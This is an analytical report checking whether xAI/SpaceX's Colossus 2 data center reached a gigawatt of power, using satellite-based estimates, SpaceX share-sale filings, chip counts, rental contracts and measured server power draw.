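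Epoch AI calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the on-site generation about 900 MW. These estimates are 10% and 5% below the filing's 946 MW, well within the method's margin of error, so they do not contradict it. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, however, the site could not quite have run every chip at full load in mid-June.

The series also supports Epoch AI's January forecast. The site needed 714 MW of IT power to reach a gigawatt of facility power, and it passed that level between 6 April and 15 June. If growth was steady, it did so around 10 May. Growth was probably uneven, because xAI adds chips in large batches, but the electricity supply also passed a gigawatt between mid-April and mid-May. The site therefore reached a gigawatt of facility power nearly four months after Musk announced it.

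These dates are approximate because high-resolution images are sporadic. Free images arrive about every three days but are too coarse to count fans, and clouds can obscure the ground. Epoch AI warns that a site may be well past a threshold by the time an image or document shows it. This delay leaves little doubt about January, since the image came only four days before Musk's post. It matters more for the following months, when the recorded capacity nearly doubled between one entry and the next.

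Colossus 2 took much longer to reach a gigawatt of IT power. On 6 November Epoch AI still put it at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. By 30 November it had raised its estimate to 1,246 MW and ranked Colossus 2 first. The increase reportedly reflects Building 3, with an assessment dated 28 October. If so, the 6 November ranking was already out of date.

That would have been fast. Epoch AI normally assumes 150 days between the completion of a roof and the start of operations, to allow for fitting out the building and installing racks and networks. Building 3's roof was only half finished on 15 June, so even if xAI had completed it that day, the 150 days would have ended on 12 November. But 150 days is a default for the whole industry, and xAI has often built faster than its rivals.

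Epoch AI's summary describes the site as "drawing" 1,246 MW, but the figure is a capacity and average use is probably well below it.

### The missed April target and the December forecast

Musk's post had also promised 1.5 GW in April. On 6 April Colossus 2 had about 490 MW of IT power, or 686 MW of facility power, less than half the target on either measure. If Musk meant facility power, the target corresponds to 1,071 MW of IT power, which the site passed between mid-June and late November. If he meant IT power, the site has still not reached the target, and Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW for 25 February 2027, ten months late.

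Other developers have also announced milestones before reaching them. The Federation of American Scientists compared statements by Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, with images of its site in Ajman. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

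On 6 December 2026 Musk forecast that the IT power capacity of Colossus 2 would double within about 30 days. TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a Chinese news item, calculated a total of about 2.5 GW from a starting point of 1,246 MW. This forecast is easier to check than the January claim because Musk specified the measure this time.

Such a doubling is hard to reconcile with what is known about the site, because it would add 1,246 MW in a month, or about 42 MW a day. Colossus 2's fastest recorded growth was 456 MW in the 70 days between 6 April and 15 June, or 6.5 MW a day. The new total would also be about 960 MW more than Epoch AI projects for February, and larger than the planned final size of any data center in its November ranking.

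Electricity would be another obstacle. Even at a peak PUE of 1.2, 2.5 GW of IT power would need about 3 GW of supply. The temporary turbines on site in July could produce perhaps 1.5 to 1.8 GW, and the grid link that Musk described in November would add almost 1 GW. SpaceXAI would need that link and a good part of the permanent gas plant working within weeks, plus enough cooling for twice as many computers. It could more easily have the chips delivered and installed by 5 January 2027, when the 30 days end, than have them all running at full power.

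## Installed chips and their rated power in SpaceX's filings

SpaceX told investors that the chips at its two Colossus sites had a combined rated power of about 1.0 GW on 31 March 2026, ten weeks after Musk's post. Colossus 2 probably accounted for about 0.7 GW of that. In January, the chips listed for Colossus 2 had a rated power of between 210 and 430 MW, depending on when one large batch arrived.

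### The claim in the share-sale filings

A company files a registration statement, Form S-1, to sell shares to the American public. Investors can sue if the filing misleads them, so it is better evidence than a post on X. SpaceX's confidential first draft, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dates from 30 March. A public version was out by 20 May, when Willison (2026) quoted from it, and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 1 June.

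In both the March draft and the June amendment, SpaceX calls itself the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". It states this as fact, but calls its clusters only "what we believe to be" the largest on Earth. In the passages where it claims to be first, SpaceX doesn't compare Colossus 2 with a rival's site.

SpaceX's June glossary defines "gigawatt-scale" loosely, as anything "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more" of electrical power. A facility that is only planned can therefore qualify, and so can a power plant without any computers. Under this definition, Colossus 2 could have been gigawatt-scale before xAI switched on any chips there, because the company had planned a 1.2 GW gas plant for the site from the start. The March draft used the term without defining it, though its glossary defined "terawatt-scale" in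 the same way.

In the March version, SpaceX treated three data centers as parts of the cluster: Colossus 1, a Memphis building then called MACROHARD, and a Southaven building called MACROHARDRR. By the June version, it had renamed the last two COLOSSUS II and no longer described Colossus 1 as part of the cluster in its glossary. In March, it had also compared its construction cost of $2.7 million per megawatt with an industry benchmark of $12.3 million, but in June it wrote only that its costs were "considerably lower".

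SpaceX also changed the power figure. In March it wrote that Colossus 1 and MACROHARD "collectively provide 0.7 gigawatts of compute power", and in June that Colossus 1 and Colossus II "collectively provide approximately 1.0 gigawatt". The only gigawatt of computing in the June filing is therefore the combined figure for two sites about eight miles apart, and SpaceX had just removed one of them from its description of the cluster.

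### Nameplate Compute Draw

The 1.0 GW comes from a metric that SpaceX calls Nameplate Compute Draw:

Nameplate Compute Draw = number of GPUs installed × all-in power draw per GPU.

SpaceX calculates the metric at the end of each quarter. Despite the word "draw", it measures rated power, and SpaceX states that it "does not represent actual power consumption or utilization." A chip counts once it is in the building, even if nobody has switched it on. The metric excludes cooling, power distribution losses, lighting and other facility overhead.

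SpaceX does not define "all-in". The metric must include the servers, but may or may not include the network switches and storage. It could therefore be either server power or IT power, which differ by 14% in Epoch AI's model.

SpaceX's figures for each batch of chips help somewhat. The table lists these figures and the power per chip calculated from them.

| Batch | Chips | Compute power | Power per chip | Time to bring online |
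|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, initial cluster | about 100,000 H100 | about 130 MW | 1.30 kW | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, GB200 cluster | about 110,000 GB200 | about 210 MW | 1.91 kW | 91 days |
| Colossus 2, GB300 cluster | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 2.00 kW | 64 days |
| Colossus 2, expansion | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | about 1.8 kW | still to come on 1 June |

Epoch AI allows 139 MW of IT power for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1, or 1.39 kW each. Dividing by 1.14 gives 1.22 kW of server power. SpaceX's figure of 1.30 kW is almost exactly halfway between the two, and its GB200 figure also falls between Epoch AI's server and IT power for that chip. So Epoch AI's reading of "compute power" as server power is reasonable, but it may slightly overstate the site's total power. At a peak PUE of 1.4, running all those chips at full load would take about 1.6 GW of facility power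 if SpaceX's gigawatt is server power, or 1.4 GW if it is IT power.

The filings describe only the initial cluster at Colossus 1. Epoch AI puts the full site at 230,000 chips: 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s. When Anthropic rented the site in May, it said the site had over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. Epoch AI's figure of 340 MW of IT power corresponds to about 298 MW of server power. Applying SpaceX's power per chip to the same mix gives about 317 MW. The site's contribution to Nameplate Compute Draw should therefore be close to 0.3 GW.

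### Whether a GB200 is one chip or two

Nvidia's product names make these counts easy to misread. Strictly, a GB200 is a "superchip" module with two B200 GPUs and a CPU. Nvidia's standard rack for it, the GB200 NVL72, holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. "110,000 GB200 processors" could therefore mean 110,000 GPUs or 220,000. Epoch AI has found that industry sources usually mean single GPUs in such counts.

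The power figures show that SpaceX also counts each GPU separately. Epoch AI estimates that adding 30,000 B200s to Colossus 1 raised its IT power from 278 to 340 MW, or 2.07 kW per GPU, of which 1.81 kW is server power. A module with two GPUs would need about 3.6 kW of server power. SpaceX's figure of 1.91 kW per processor fits one GPU and is far too low for two. The GB300s, at 2 kW each, are also single GPUs.

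Colossus 2 therefore has 440,000 GPUs totaling 830 MW on SpaceX's list, including the expansion. Anyone who doubles the chip count by reading the names literally will overestimate the site's computing capacity by a factor of two.

### The total in January

Epoch AI estimates IT power from a chip count with this formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead.

The IT overhead is the 1.14 ratio of IT power to server power.

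SpaceX's figure of 210 MW for the GB200 cluster is the number of chips times the power per chip. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.14 to get 239 MW of IT power, then by a peak PUE of 1.4 to get about 335 MW of facility power. The result is its mid-January estimate for Colossus 2, which is less than a gigawatt even with Colossus 1 added.

This assumes that the 110,000 GB300s had not yet arrived. Epoch AI dated their arrival from the cooling equipment, which was ready by 6 April. But xAI could have installed the chips before there was enough cooling to run them.

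SpaceX's filings are consistent with an earlier date. SpaceX wrote that it brought the GB300 cluster online in 64 days, "following the initial cluster". Epoch AI associates the GB200 cluster with an image from 19 October 2025, and 64 days after that is 22 December. But SpaceX did not specify when the 64 days began, so they could have started well after October.

The 0.7 GW figure in the March draft is similarly ambiguous. The two Colossus 2 clusters and Colossus 1 total 728 to 747 MW, which rounds to 0.7 GW. Most of the operating figures in the draft are for 31 December 2025. If the 0.7 GW figure is too, the GB300s were probably in place before Musk's post. But SpaceX used the present tense and submitted the draft on 30 March, so the figure may describe the end of the first quarter.

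The table gives the result for both possibilities.

| Chips at Colossus 2 on 17 January | IT power, Colossus 2 | Facility power, Colossus 2 | IT power, both sites | Facility power, both sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 GB200s | 239 MW | 335 MW | 579 MW | 811 MW |
| 110,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s | 490 MW | 686 MW | 830 MW | 1,162 MW |

Colossus 2's rated power is below a gigawatt in every case. The only total above a gigawatt requires counting both sites, adding cooling and electrical losses, and assuming that xAI had installed every GB300 by mid-January. Musk's post, however, was about Colossus 2 and did not mention the older site. The total is also rated power, and Colossus 2 could not have run both of its clusters at full load at the time, because it had only about 350 MW of cooling and 354 to 404 MW of usable turbine capacity.

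If the GB300s arrived earlier, xAI's total would also be closer to the more than one million H100-equivalents it claimed across the two sites. Epoch AI credits the two Colossus 2 clusters with 556,000. Adding 276,000 for Colossus 1 makes 832,000, which is still about a sixth short of a million.

### The gap in the March total

By 31 March the listed clusters added up to about 0.74 GW, but SpaceX reported 1.0 GW. Rounding cannot explain the gap of about 0.26 GW, because it could have raised the reported figure by at most 0.05 GW.

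Some of the expansion's chips could account for the gap. Nameplate Compute Draw includes chips as soon as they are in the building, whereas SpaceX's list gives clusters it has brought online, plus an expansion that it described on 1 June as not yet fully operational. At 1.8 to 2 kW each, 125,000 to 150,000 of the expansion's 220,000 GB300s would make up the difference. In the March draft, SpaceX described the Southaven building as the "next phase of expansion" and left it out of the 0.7 GW figure. The June figure includes Southaven, so the increase from 0.7 to 1.0 GW may simply reflect chips in that building.

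Anthropic's contract is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. According to the passage Willison quoted, Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month for capacity at both Colossus sites, with a reduced fee while capacity was "ramping in May and June 2026". SpaceX would have needed this period if many of its chips were in place but not yet ready to use, but it might also have needed time to move its own work elsewhere.

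The figures for other quarters complicate the explanation. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports that SpaceX ended June with 1.4 GW of nameplate compute and expected to exceed 2 GW by the end of the year. A separate Fortune article (2026) on the same results puts the figure a year earlier at 400 MW. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives a total of 1.7 GW by 30 September.

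The next table compares these totals with the chips known to have been at the two sites. The June 2025 figure is a range because the 30,000 B200s at Colossus 1 may not have arrived by then.

| Date | Nameplate Compute Draw | Known chips | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 0.4 GW | 0.24–0.32 GW | 0.08–0.16 GW |
| 31 March 2026 | 1.0 GW | 0.73–0.75 GW | 0.25–0.27 GW |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 1.13–1.15 GW | 0.25–0.27 GW |
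| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW | no list of clusters | – |

SpaceX's total exceeds the known chips each time, even in June 2025, before the Colossus 2 clusters existed. If the gap in March consisted only of expansion chips that were not yet running, it should have closed by the end of June, when the list includes the whole expansion, but it stayed the same size. SpaceX may have installed another batch by then, since it described the expansion as "at least" 220,000 chips and "over" 400 MW.

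The gap could also come from GPUs outside Memphis and Southaven, because the metric covers all GPUs in "our data centers", although SpaceX attributes approximately the full 1.0 GW to the two Colossus sites. Or the company may use a higher power per chip for the metric than for its list of clusters. If the metric is IT power and the list is server power, the known chips in March come to 830 MW, which narrows the gap to about 170 MW but doesn't close it. The most likely explanation is a combination, with chips installed ahead of use making up most of the gap in March.

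### What the totals imply for Colossus 2

Subtracting 0.3 GW for Colossus 1 leaves about 0.7 GW at Colossus 2 on 31 March, in line with Measured AI's estimate for the two buildings there. If that is server power, it corresponds to about 790 MW of IT power and 1,100 MW of facility power, well above Epoch AI's figures of 490 and 686 MW for 6 April.

Colossus 2 may have had enough chips to use a gigawatt of facility power by the end of March, more than a month before the date Epoch AI's series suggests. But its turbines and cooling could not yet have supported all of those chips, so May is still the better date for when the site could use a gigawatt.

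The same subtraction for 30 June leaves about 1.1 GW of server power at Colossus 2, or roughly 1.25 GW of IT power. That would put the site above a gigawatt by one of the strictest measures, server power. Epoch AI estimated 946 MW for the same month and did not raise its figure to 1,246 MW until November. Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt of IT power by the end of June if the chips behind the unexplained quarter of a gigawatt were there, but in the second half of the year if they were somewhere else or if SpaceX's figure for power per chip is too high.

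SpaceX's figures have also remained higher than Epoch AI's since then. Epoch AI's late-November estimates for the two sites total 1,586 MW of IT power, or about 1.4 GW of server power. SpaceX had reported 1.7 GW two months earlier. The difference of about 20% is within Epoch AI's stated margin of error, but it is in the same direction as before.

In August, SpaceX told investors to expect more than 2 GW by the end of the year. Musk's forecast of 6 December would take Colossus 2 to about 2.5 GW of IT power within a month. In SpaceX's metric, that is about 2.2 GW, or 2.5 GW with Colossus 1. The forecast is consistent with the August guidance but exceeds the 2 GW figure by about half a gigawatt.

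### The 550,000 chips

The figure of 550,000 chips in Epoch AI's January rebuttal was originally a planned number. Musk's July 2025 phrase, "first batch of 550k", could mean a first batch containing 550,000 chips or the first part of a 550,000-chip order. The cluster that came online that autumn had 110,000 chips, so only the second meaning fits.

xAI still had to raise money for the chips in September 2025. In January 2026 Colossus 2 had 110,000 of them, or 220,000 if the GB300s were already there. That is between a fifth and two-fifths of the plan. The clusters that SpaceX listed in June, including the unfinished expansion, came to at least 440,000.

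Every batch SpaceX has listed at Colossus 2 is a multiple of 110,000 chips, and the planned 550,000 is five times that number. One more batch of 110,000 GB300s would complete the plan and add about 220 MW, close to the power missing from the list at the end of June. Colossus 2 may therefore have reached 550,000 chips around then, almost a year after Musk's post about them and five months after the announcement of a gigawatt cluster. This is an inference from the power totals, because SpaceX has not listed such a batch.

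## Whether the chips form one training cluster

Colossus 2 was probably a single training cluster in January 2026. Its chips seem to have been in one building and from one generation, and they had no known outside users. But there were only 110,000 to 220,000 of them, with 239 to 490 MW of IT power. By the time the site had equipment for a gigawatt, SpaceX was renting out much of it to other companies.

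### How chips share a training run

A large model has too many parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to fit on one chip. Engineers spread each copy of the model over a group of chips and run many copies at once on different data. The chips that share a copy pass partial results to each other several times for every layer of the model. The copies communicate with each other less often. At the end of each step, they average their gradients, which are the changes to the parameters that each copy proposes based on its own data.

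Most large training runs are synchronous, meaning no chip starts the next step until all of them have the averaged result. One slow chip or connection delays all the others. Chips can work as one cluster only if the network between them is fast enough to keep this waiting short.

The averaging gives a rough idea of how fast a link between two buildings or cities has to be. Suppose the chips at each end add up their own gradients and send only the total across. Then

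transfer time = number of parameters × bits per gradient / link capacity.

Training a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits per gradient produces 16 terabits of gradients to send at each training step. Sending them takes 1.6 seconds over a link of 10 terabits per second, or 0.16 seconds at 100 terabits per second. If a step lasts five seconds, the slower link could lengthen it by almost a third, unless the operator sends the data while the chips are still calculating.

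Distance matters less than capacity for this exchange. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a signal needs 0.065 milliseconds to cover the 13 km between Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. That delay is negligible once per step, but it would add up for the exchanges within a copy of the model, which can happen thousands of times per step. Engineers therefore keep those exchanges inside a rack or a small group of racks.

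Nvidia's hardware reflects this division of work. The GPUs in a GB200 NVL72 rack communicate over NVLink, which runs through short copper cables. By Nvidia's specifications, each GPU can send 7.2 terabits per second to the others in its rack. Between racks, the standard design gives each GPU 0.4 terabits per second over optical fiber and switches, an eighteenth as much. For 110,000 GPUs, the connections between racks total 44,000 terabits per second. A 100-terabit-per-second link to another site would have less than a four-hundredth of that capacity.

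### The links between the Colossus buildings

In January the chips at Colossus 2 were probably all in the original warehouse, since Epoch AI saw no cooling array for a second building until April. The Memphis and Southaven buildings are a few hundred feet apart, close enough for ordinary data center optics, and both hold Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so SpaceX could run them as one cluster. It told investors that they are part of one. No figures for the capacity of the links between the buildings appear to be public, so the evidence that they do run as one cluster is the company's own statement.

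SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on all three data centers together, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026). They said that the company ran into delays when it connected Colossus 1 to the other two, and that aging network equipment made the problem worse. SpaceX decided that the older site would be worth more as a rental, and Anthropic rented all of it in May.

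Ludlow puts the sites more than 10 miles apart, though the straight-line distance is about eight miles. At either distance, a signal travels between them in under a tenth of a millisecond, which cannot by itself explain much waiting. Limited link capacity or older switches at Colossus 1 would explain the delays better.

The sources also blamed the mix of chips at Colossus 1. Epoch AI's estimates imply that a GB200 does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit computing as an H100. If both had equal shares of the work, the GB200 would finish in 40% of the H100's time and wait for the other 60%. Engineers can give the older chips smaller shares, but it is hard to keep several chip types balanced.

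SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* repeats the account without adding a source. By 1 June, eleven days before the Bloomberg report, SpaceX had dropped Colossus 1 from the description of the cluster in its filings. This is consistent with the account but doesn't prove it, because SpaceX had by then rented out the site and had reason to drop it anyway. Still, the combined 1.0 GW that SpaceX reported for 31 March most likely covered at least two clusters.

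### "Coherent" and "training"

SpaceX uses "coherent" throughout its June filing but does not define it in the glossary. In chip design, the word describes processors that always read the same contents from shared memory, which no cluster of this size offers. The company's closest explanation is a passage about "cluster-level coherence through tight integration across software and hardware systems". This could describe a network that joins every chip, but it gives no speed or number of chips that an outsider could check.

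The wording also varies within the filing. In its list of milestones, SpaceX claims the first "gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" and the "largest coherent supercomputer", both dated 2026, without stating the supercomputer's size. Elsewhere, it combines the two claims into a single coherent gigawatt-scale cluster.

SpaceX defines an "AI training cluster" as a system for "training and running" advanced models, so the term in its filings also covers inference. This broader definition matters little for the January claim, because training seems to have been the site's main purpose then. In a passage Willison quotes, SpaceX told investors in May that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2.

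On 8 April Musk posted a list of seven models in training at Colossus 2, according to *SpaceXAI Colossus 2 Is Training 7 AI Models at Once* (2026), a blog post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories. One was an image generator, and the other six ranged from one trillion to ten trillion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 220,000 chips that week, so the average run could have used at most about 31,000 of them, or 60 MW of server power. The largest model probably used far more.

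Because seven runs were under way at once, no single run was using the whole site. The chips could still have formed one cluster, since an operator can divide a single network among several jobs and later give all of it to one. The best evidence for a single gigawatt cluster would be one synchronous run across enough chips to need a gigawatt, and neither Musk nor SpaceX appears to have reported such a run.

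### Renting out the capacity

SpaceX cannot train its own models on chips it rents out, so its agreements with other companies divide the site more firmly. Anthropic's agreement covers about 325,000 GPUs across both Colossus sites, according to *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Google agreed on 5 June to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 more, with the full fee starting in October. Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an investor's newsletter, quotes these terms from the company's filings.

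The table shows the known users other than SpaceX's own AI division.

| User | Timing | GPUs | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From May 2026, at the full fee after June | About 325,000 | All of Colossus 1; about 95,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 (estimate) |
| Google | Full fee from October 2026, with less capacity before | About 110,000 | Not named; probably Colossus 2 |
| Reflection AI | From July 2026 | About 18,000–39,000 (estimate) | Colossus 2 |
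| Cursor | By August 2026 | No figure | Colossus 2 |

Robonomics estimated the 95,000 GPUs for Anthropic by subtracting the 230,000 at Colossus 1 from the total. SpaceX did not name the site for Google's chips. But Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, so Google's chips are almost certainly at Colossus 2 unless SpaceX has many GPUs elsewhere. The number of chips for Google also matches the size of one of the batches SpaceX installed at Colossus 2.

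Reflection AI, a developer of open models, is renting GB300 chips inside Colossus 2 to train its own models, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). It will pay $150 million a month. Google pays about $8,400 a month per GPU, and Anthropic pays an average of about $3,800 for a mix that includes many older chips. At those prices, Reflection's fee would buy 18,000 to 39,000 GPUs. Robonomics estimates a much larger 140 to 250 MW for this deal, but it seems to have divided the multiyear contract's total value by an annual price.

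Cursor hardly counts as an outside customer any more. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that SpaceX agreed in the second quarter to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion. By October, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) listed the acquisition among the reasons SpaceX's AI revenue had grown.

The three other than Cursor would have about 223,000 to 244,000 GPUs at Colossus 2. That is slightly more than half of the 440,000 on SpaceX's June list, or just over two-fifths if the site has since reached 550,000. At 1.9 to 2 kW per GPU, it comes to roughly 425 to 490 MW of server power.

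Epoch AI's late-November estimate of 1,246 MW of IT power for the site equals about 1,090 MW of server power. After those three agreements, SpaceX would have 600 to 670 MW left for its own work. With cooling and losses, that comes to about a gigawatt of facility power, so SpaceX could perhaps still claim a gigawatt cluster of its own by the easiest measure to meet.

Further contracts probably take it below that level. In August the company said it had signed about $6.7 billion in additional cloud contracts, which last around six months and build up from October, according to *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录* (瓦砾村夫, 2026), a Chinese account of its earnings call. At Google's price per GPU, that would pay for about 134,000 chips, or another 255 MW. The account does not name the customers or the site, and some of the chips could be in a different data center.

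The dated agreements are all from May or later, so they don't affect Musk's January claim. They count against SpaceX's 1 June statement that the Colossus 2 data centers "are part of our coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", because by then Anthropic had a contract for some of those chips. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic was using Colossus 1 for inference. If so, part of the 1.0 GW was no longer being used for training.

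SpaceX could put the cluster back together. After an initial period, either side can end the Anthropic, Google or Reflection agreement with 90 days' notice, and Ludlow quotes Musk as saying "we might need it back at some point" about the Anthropic capacity. Ending the Anthropic agreement would cost SpaceX the full fee of $3.75 billion a quarter, equal to about half of the $7.56 billion in revenue that Gerut reports for its AI segment in the third quarter.

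### Clusters spread over several sites

Musk's claim assumes that a cluster is in one place, but chips in different cities might also count as one cluster. Other companies had been working on linking chips across cities for longer than xAI had.

Google has the best evidence that synchronous training across data centers works. It wrote in its December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models that it had trained the largest one this way. It kept frequent data exchanges within groups of tightly connected chips and averaged gradients between the groups. In its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5, Google again described synchronous training across several data centers, using multiple groups of 8,960 TPUs, which are its own chips.

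That is why Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues set Google aside when they ranked Colossus 1 as the largest single cluster. They explained the exception only by calling Google the "master of multi-datacenter-training". Ranking Google by its largest building would leave out chips it can use in the same run, but counting all its linked sites would compare a network of data centers with Colossus 1, a single converted factory.

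Google has not shown that any of these runs reached a gigawatt. It did not disclose the total number of chips or how much power they used. Even if each chip needed a kilowatt, including its share of the servers and network, a group of 8,960 would use about 9 MW, and a gigawatt would take more than 110 such groups. SemiAnalysis forecast in September 2024 that Google would be able to train at gigawatt scale across several campuses in 2025. Google may well have had that ability before Musk's post, but the forecast does not prove it.

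The evidence for a single Microsoft cluster is mostly an announcement. In November 2025, Microsoft presented its new Atlanta data center, which had begun operating in October, as one half of an "AI superfactory". A dedicated fiber network would connect it to a similar site in Wisconsin so that customers could run one training job across both. But Microsoft had said in September that the Wisconsin site would open in early 2026, so that site was still unfinished in November. The company did not report any model trained across the two sites or give their combined power.

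Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin sites are roughly 1,000 km apart, so data takes at least 5 milliseconds to travel each way. That is short enough for averaging gradients once per step, but far too long for the constant exchanges between chips that share a copy of the model. Microsoft said it had added 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year, but that figure doesn't show how much data the cables can carry between the two sites, which matters more for training.

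Amazon came closest to a gigawatt before January. On 29 October 2025, eleven weeks before Musk's post, Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that Project Rainier, the system Amazon built for Anthropic, required roughly a gigawatt. Ron Diamant, an Amazon engineer, gave the power figure, and a person familiar with the project said the system was spread over Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi.

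Rainier may not have reached a full gigawatt by that day. Albergotti wrote that Claude was running on a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Diamant put Rainier's potential speed at 1,300 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations per second), which matches a million Trainium2 chips at their peak 8-bit rate of 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each. But Amazon's announcement the same day gave nearly 500,000 chips for Rainier and said Anthropic was due to be using more than a million by the end of the year. At a kilowatt per chip, Rainier would have had about half a gigawatt in October. It would have reached a gigawatt around New Year if Amazon kept to its schedule and all the additional chips were for Rainier.

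According to Albergotti, most of Rainier's chips handled inference. Anthropic used a portion of them for training in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when more people were using Claude. Neither Amazon nor Anthropic appears to have reported a training run that used chips in all three states together, so Rainier may have been several clusters.

If Rainier's separate sites count as one cluster, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 should too. Their combined rated facility power was roughly 0.8 to 1.2 GW in January, so xAI might have had a gigawatt across linked sites at about the same time as Amazon. This depends on using rated power and on treating the two sites as linked, although xAI's engineers reportedly could not get the connection between them to work well.

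## Power drawn and computing done

A site rated at a gigawatt seldom draws that much. Epoch AI considers an average draw of 60–80% of capacity typical. At that rate, Colossus 2 would have averaged about 200 to 270 MW in January 2026, when its facility power was 335 MW. By late November its facility power had grown to 1,744 MW, which implies an average of about 1,050 to 1,400 MW.

To average a gigawatt, a site needs between 1,250 and 1,667 MW of capacity. Colossus 2 had about 1,324 MW of facility power in mid-June, so it probably began to average a gigawatt between then and November. Its IT power of 1,246 MW is still just below that range, since 80% of it is 997 MW. No other site in Epoch AI's database has more IT power, so probably no site in the database has averaged a gigawatt of computing load.

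These ranges describe typical sites, and nobody appears to have published a meter reading for Colossus 2. The Daily Memphian's *What a year’s worth of xAI power bills tell us* (2025) draws on xAI's utility bills, but those are for Colossus 1. Utility bills would show little of Colossus 2's electricity use because nearly all of its electricity came from its own turbines. Records of the gas those turbines burned would be more useful.

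The closest public evidence of the site's power draw is the NAACP's thermal images from October 2025. The turbines shown running could supply only about half of the site's facility power, so either the site was drawing far less than its capacity or the images missed some running turbines.

### Why use falls below capacity

Operators bring data halls into service in stages, and chips can sit in a building for weeks before they do any work. Once training starts, chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. When a chip fails, the whole run may stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model.

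An operator can't simply fill the gap with more computers, because the electrical equipment has to handle the peaks as well as the average. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centers by Patel and colleagues, which found that training left only about 3% of the power free at its peaks. The chips in a training run all run hard at the same moments. Inference left about 21%, since requests from different users peak at different times.

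Some capacity also goes unused because of how the power is divided inside the building. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 GB200 chips, part of a planned 1 GW cluster. Electricity reaches the racks through 60 main switchboards of about 3 MW each, and some of these feed more equipment than others. In a synchronous run, the switchboard with the least power to spare limits every chip. Meta found that this imbalance left 5–10% of its power unusable.

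### Measured power of AI servers

Servers also draw less than their rated power during training. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data from a cloud company, all for servers with eight H100s and a rating of 10.2 kW. Vercellino and colleagues measured servers with four H100s each at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, recording power every tenth of a second.

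| Hardware | Workload | Power drawn | Rated power | Share of rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-GPU server | Training a 13-billion-parameter Llama model | 7.79 kW average | 10.2 kW | 76% | Newkirk and colleagues |
| 64 8-GPU servers | Training GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters | 7.67 kW average per server | 10.2 kW | 75% | Newkirk and colleagues |
| 64 8-GPU servers | Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model | 5.91 kW average per server | 10.2 kW | 58% | Newkirk and colleagues |
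| One 8-GPU server | Training an image classifier in small batches | 4.60 kW average | 10.2 kW | 45% | Newkirk and colleagues |
| 16 4-GPU servers | Training the image generator Stable Diffusion | 12–48 kW in total | 56.3 kW (GPUs and CPUs only) | 21–85% | Vercellino and colleagues |

The highest reading for any 8-GPU server was 8.76 kW, or 86% of its rating. A stress test that ran the GPUs and CPUs at full load drew only 8.4 kW. The GPUs themselves can nearly reach their rated power, as Vercellino and colleagues got theirs to 696 W out of 700 W. A whole server's rating therefore seems to include a margin for parts that rarely peak together.

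Those servers are a generation older than the ones at Colossus 2. Meta's data center has the same GB200 chips as Colossus 2's first cluster, but Meta runs them below their 1,200 W rating. It planned to cap each chip at 960 W, then raised the cap to 1,020 W after measuring racks under load. In Meta's simulations, lowering the cap from 1,200 to 1,000 W made each chip 5% slower but cut its power by 17%. More chips then fit into the same power budget, and Ardestani and colleagues estimate that the whole cluster became about a tenth faster.

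A Meta rack with 36 chips could draw 72.1 kW with every part at its maximum. Meta budgeted 49.2 kW, or 68% of that, and its measurements at the 1,020 W cap were close to the budget. The budget is 1.37 kW per chip, while SpaceX's filing implies 1.91 kW. If SpaceX's servers behaved like Meta's, the first cluster at Colossus 2 would need about 150 MW during training, not 210 MW. This estimate is rough because the two companies' racks differ and SpaceX may let its chips run closer to their rating. Still, SpaceX's Nameplate Compute Draw is probably higher than what its servers use.

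Power draw is hard to measure accurately, even for the operator. Ardestani and colleagues found that the meters built into Meta's racks consistently read too high, and they corrected the readings using sensors in the panels that each supply several racks.

### Swings in load

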